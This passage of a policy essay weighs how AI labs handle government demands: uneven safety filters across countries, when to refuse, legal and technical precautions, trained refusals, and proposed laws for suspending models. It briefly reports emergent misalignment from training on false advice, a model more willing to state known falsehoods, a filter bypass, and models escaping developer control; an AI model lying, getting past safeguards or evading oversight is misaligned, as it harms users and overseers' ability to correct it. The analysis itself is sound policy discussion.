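The safety risk still depends on how a lab carries out a speech rule. A filter or a plain refusal should leave the model's behavior elsewhere unchanged. Training a model to give false answers is riskier, because several research groups have produced emergent misalignment by training models on incorrect advice. Nobody has shown that false history has the same effect as false medical advice, but a lab would have good reason not to try it. The lab might also be able to produce propaganda without that training. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1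 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow instructions to state things it knew were false, if it judged the harm to be low.

Safeguards against catastrophic misuse are different because the victims can be anywhere. Suppose a lab offers a model in 20 countries with equal numbers of users. In 19 of them, its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon. In the other, where the government objected to the filter, it blocks 60%. The average is 97%, but an attacker can choose the country with the weak filter. If attempts are independent, someone who tries five times has about a 5% chance of getting through the strong filter at least once and a 92% chance of getting through the weak one. Everyone's protection is then close to that of the weakest version an attacker can reach.

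The figures are invented and the argument is an inference, but it needs few assumptions, mainly that attackers can reach the weak version. A public chatbot that checks only internet addresses is easy to reach from abroad, while a model on a classified network is much harder to reach, so Anthropic can defend giving Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers more easily than it could defend a weaker public filter in one country.

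The lab also has to trust the customer, because vetting keeps strangers away from a version with looser rules but doesn't limit what the customer does with it. In its early exceptions for government agencies, Anthropic kept its rules on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations, and limited the exceptions to models at level 2 on its own safety scale. By October 2025 it was planning to let customers such as the Defense Department use Claude Gov to conduct cyber operations, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

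## Should a lab refuse, and what can it do in advance?

A lab that doesn't trust a government with a less restricted model has to decide whether it may refuse to supply one. Much of the disagreement over refusal is about who should set the limits on a model's use. Some people would leave that decision to elected officials, some would leave it to legislatures, and others think a company has duties of its own that no government can cancel.

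### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth and his supporters want elected officials to choose among the lawful uses of a model, because voters can remove a president but not a lab's chief executive. A company can also change its policy without outside approval. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and deleted the promise in February 2025.

This is a good argument for letting the government decide what the military does, but a weaker one for making a particular company help. When Google's staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, the company let its contract expire and the Pentagon carried on with other suppliers. A government can also run a model itself, and Grogan (2026) points out in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government that holds a model's weights doesn't depend on the vendor's policy. The case for compulsion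 gets stronger if only one lab has a model the military needs, since that lab's refusal would come close to setting defense policy.

Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI, so that neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has to. He argues that if Congress had already limited autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military and Hegseth would never have made his threat. A statute would also bind every lab, so a cautious one wouldn't lose business to a competitor with fewer scruples.

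Legislatures are slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A legislature can also vote for something a lab considers seriously wrong.

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should obey local law and respect internationally recognized human rights. If the two conflict, a company should honor the rights as far as it can and be able to show what it did. The principles aren't legally binding.

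The Global Network Initiative applies similar ideas to censorship and demands for user data. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics. Its members promise to ask for a demand's legal basis in writing, to read the demand narrowly, and to consider challenging any demand that seems to break local law or international human rights standards. Independent assessors check whether they keep these promises.

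Human rights principles support only part of Anthropic's position against the Pentagon. The right to privacy is a good reason to resist mass surveillance. But Amodei's main objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude wasn't reliable enough, which is closer to an engineer's safety judgment than to a human rights argument.

### Statutes, threats and authoritarian states

If British police had a judge-approved warrant for a suspected kidnapper's chats, hardly anyone would want the lab to refuse. Now suppose Parliament passes a law ordering labs to help the police identify everyone at peaceful protests. Elected officials and the legislature would both be telling the lab to obey, but the UN principles would support a court challenge and as little cooperation as the law allows. If the lab lost in court and still refused, it should refuse openly and accept the penalty, because judges and voters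 can't hold a lab accountable for disobedience it keeps secret.

An old statute, such as the Defense Production Act, deserves less deference if an official is using it in a way the legislature never considered. Secrecy also weakens the democratic argument. British voters can judge the law on technical capability notices, but not what the government demanded of Apple. In both situations, a lab has good reason to have a court review the order before doing anything irreversible.

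A lab can more easily justify refusing a democratic government that threatens it with penalties the law doesn't allow. An official's authority comes from the law, so being elected doesn't entitle anyone to impose such penalties. Anthropic broke no law by keeping its two restrictions, and Congress remained free to overrule it.

Anthropic's refusal put the question before Congress, though a critic could say it achieved little else, because OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours. techyes (2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff, alarmed by the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, began writing a bill to turn the company's two limits into law. Senator Elissa Slotkin had recently introduced a bill to limit the Defense Department's use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

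Whether a lab should refuse also depends on what the government orders. A lab has reason to obey a doubtful order to withhold a model and argue later, since customers lose access only for a while and a court can restore it. If the order is to supply a surveillance tool, the lab has reason to argue before obeying, because people may go to prison before a court rules. Anthropic acted roughly this way in 2026, when it resisted Hegseth in February but switched off Fable 5 within hours of Lutnick's letter in June.

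In an authoritarian state, the democratic arguments for obeying the law mostly don't apply. In 2004 Yahoo gave Chinese police account information that helped them identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a government order about press coverage to a website abroad. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo later told the US Congress that it hadn't known what the case was about, although the police request had mentioned state secrets.

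The UN principles allow some cooperation with such a state. Under them, a lab would judge the demand more than the regime, so helping Chinese police find a kidnapped child could be right. But a lab often can't check why the police want the information, and no independent court will check for it. Its local staff may also go to prison if it refuses. The lab's most important decision is therefore whether to have people, records or weights in the country at all.

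### What a lab can prepare

A lab can take several precautions before a demand arrives. Each works against some demands and is useless against others.

| Precaution | What it helps against | What defeats it | Has a real case tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading orders narrowly and going to court | Written orders, especially vague ones | A deadline of hours, or no independent court | Yes; Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington |
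| Publishing counts of requests | Unnoticed growth in demands for data | Secrecy laws | Yes; Twitter lost a suit to publish exact figures |
| Keeping weights out of a country | Seizure and pressure on local staff | Local processing rules, hackers, orders to the parent company | Not for weights; Google did it with email |
| Serving the model only from the lab's cloud | Misuse by a government customer | A customer that insists on its own servers | Yes, for cloud services; Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit |
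| Contract terms | Looser uses that a customer wants | A statute, or a threat | Yes; the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping them |
| Nationality checks | Orders to exclude foreigners | False answers, or an order that covers everyone | No; Anthropic had no reliable check in June |
| Trained refusals | Uses that the contract no longer forbids | Retraining | Yes; the D.C. Circuit counted them against Anthropic |

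A company that needs a week to prepare a lawsuit can't challenge a demand with a 90-minute deadline in court. It can draft a request for a temporary restraining order in advance and decide who may authorize filing it outside business hours. It can also keep estimates of how much work it would take to build a custom version of its model, since Apple relied on such an estimate in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to write new software.

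Publishing counts of government requests doesn't stop any order, but it gives legislators evidence when they revise the law. Twitter sued in 2014 for permission to publish exact counts of national security demands, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2023. Some companies have instead published a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have never received a certain kind of secret order. When Reddit dropped its canary in 2016, readers could guess why, but they couldn't confirm that there was an order or learn what it said. In Britain, removing such a statement after receiving a technical capability notice might break the ban on revealing the notice.

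**Location.** When Google opened a censored search engine in China in 2006, it kept Gmail out of the country so that it wouldn't have to hand users' messages to the police. In 2009 hackers operating from China broke into Google's systems, apparently to reach the accounts of human rights activists. Similarly, a lab that keeps its weights in Oregon may avoid another country's legal demands for them, but the weights could still be stolen, and the lab remains subject to orders from the United States.

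**The lab's own cloud.** In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated using its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and in September cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. It could do this because the services ran on its machines. But it had learned of the surveillance from journalists, so running the servers wasn't enough for it to know how the customer used them.

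A military will resist giving a supplier this much control, as Michael's complaint about an "operational veto" showed. A lab that rents servers from Amazon or Google must also expect governments to send orders to those companies.

A contract can't exempt a lab from a statute, but it can settle who bears the cost of a government order. A lab could promise customers a refund and access to an older model if a government orders a shutdown. Instead of the phone call Anthropic offered the Pentagon, a lab could give military customers written criteria for exceptions and a fixed time for an answer, so that commanders could plan around them.

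**Nationality.** A lab could verify organizations instead of asking every user for a passport. On the first day of new controls, it could use its list of verified business customers to propose the kind of approved list that Lutnick adopted two weeks into the June controls. That wouldn't have satisfied the original order, and it wouldn't help people with personal accounts.

### Refusals trained into the model

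A model may still decline certain tasks after its lab has lost control of the contract, the servers and the filters. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The reasoning is that people who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of those soldiers and officials refused. If AI did that work instead, this obstacle would disappear unless the AI could refuse too.

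The constitution's test for a legitimate use of power is whether the power was gained by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and whether it is used openly. A British warrant would do better on this test than a secret request from a Chinese intelligence agency. A model inside a classified network would have trouble applying the test, because it sees only what its user shows it.

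The constitution also gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may decline a task as a conscientious objector, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or resist retraining. A trained refusal therefore delays a government but can't stop one that makes Anthropic retrain the model, or that gets the weights and retrains it, because Claude isn't supposed to resist in either case. The constitution is also written for models in general use and allows for specialized ones that don't fully fit it. That exception can matter a lot, since Anthropic retrained Claude Gov to refuse less often.

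Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, instead ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the code a constitution of sorts. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the draft also bans certain actions outright, so Microsoft isn't proposing a model that does whatever it is told.

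Both documents say a model shouldn't resist correction, but they differ in how much they rely on its moral judgment. Anthropic wants Claude to notice when the people in charge are abusing their power, while Microsoft puts more weight on keeping humans in control. A defense ministry would probably find Microsoft's approach easier to accept. But a rule that puts human control first doesn't settle whose control counts when an official and the lab want different things, and if the official is abusing the model, extra obedience makes the abuse worse.

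Microsoft hadn't used its draft in training when it asked for comments, and it plans to start using a revised version in 2027. So there is no evidence yet of how a model trained on it would treat a government's request.

### Anthropic's bill for blocking models

A lab can't fully prepare while the law lets officials improvise. On June 10, two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had called for a law letting governments block models. The proposal would let governments stop models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and fine companies in proportion to their worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Quartz (2026) reports that it would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research.

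On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), only the Commerce Department could suspend a model. To do so, it would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check the labs' models and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours.

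Under this bill, the government would have had to show a judge in June why one bypass of Fable 5's filters made a huge cyberattack imminent. It would probably have lost on the public evidence. Even if it had won, the order would have been based on the model's danger rather than its users' nationality, so a programmer in Ohio and one in Madrid would have had the same access.

Safety advocates thought the bill protected Anthropic too well. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

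Hashim preferred the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, partly because it sets standards for evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and the lab could pay them. Charlie Bullock expected these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

The draft would also override some state laws on AI safety and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This would help a lab keep one set of rules within the United States. But Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules as the technology changed. In July, Bullock (2026) had made a related complaint about the Great American AI Act in *Congress Should Do Something*. He considered the act the best federal framework for advanced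 AI yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, promised to revise the draft bill's wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his defense of the rest of the bill. Cimino said that the damage thresholds came from California law, that courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency, and that a power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse.

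Mowshowitz replied that some AI disasters can't be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He pointed out that the government had already done this to Fable 5, in an ad hoc way that damaged relations with allies. He would prefer a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court.

Anthropic's fear of abuse and Mowshowitz's fear of delay are both reasonable, and a statute could address both. It could, for example, let Commerce suspend a model for seven days if Commerce published its reasons. Only a judge could extend the suspension. Such a law would have given officials time to examine the bypass in June, and Anthropic would have known how to get the model back.

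None of this would help much if officials could bypass the new process. Cimino said the draft wouldn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, even though it bars any other agency from suspending a model. If he is right, Lutnick could send the same letter again and call it a license requirement. To prevent that, Congress would have to require that a safety concern about a public model go through the court process, whichever official raises it.

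The politics may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to push for AI legislation but notes that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Meanwhile, labs are taking part in a government review whose rules aren't public. IAPP reports that the White House shared an outline with a handful of technology companies, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the details.

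Congress could also narrow other conflicts by limiting the emergency supply power, as proposed in H.R. 7688, and the government could do so by negotiating more CLOUD Act agreements.

### Shared testing under the Paris Call

Governments would have less reason to issue separate orders if they trusted the same tests. On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits governments, researchers and labs to a common framework for evaluating advanced models. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, build a public repository and share information about serious incidents.

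A lab could then test a model once and show the results to several governments. Officials in one country would also find it harder to restrict a model based on an evaluation nobody else had seen. In June, a shared process could have let Britain and the United States compare their results on Fable 5 before Lutnick acted, but only if the United States had joined.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. The Dutch government lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, as signatories. Stanciuc counted six governments and ten companies. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. It sets no shared limits on risk, and labs promise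 to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The declaration could even preserve some differences between countries, because labs commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, and those standards may differ until the common framework exists. The signatory labs also acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but the signatory governments make no promise not to order a lab to remove them.
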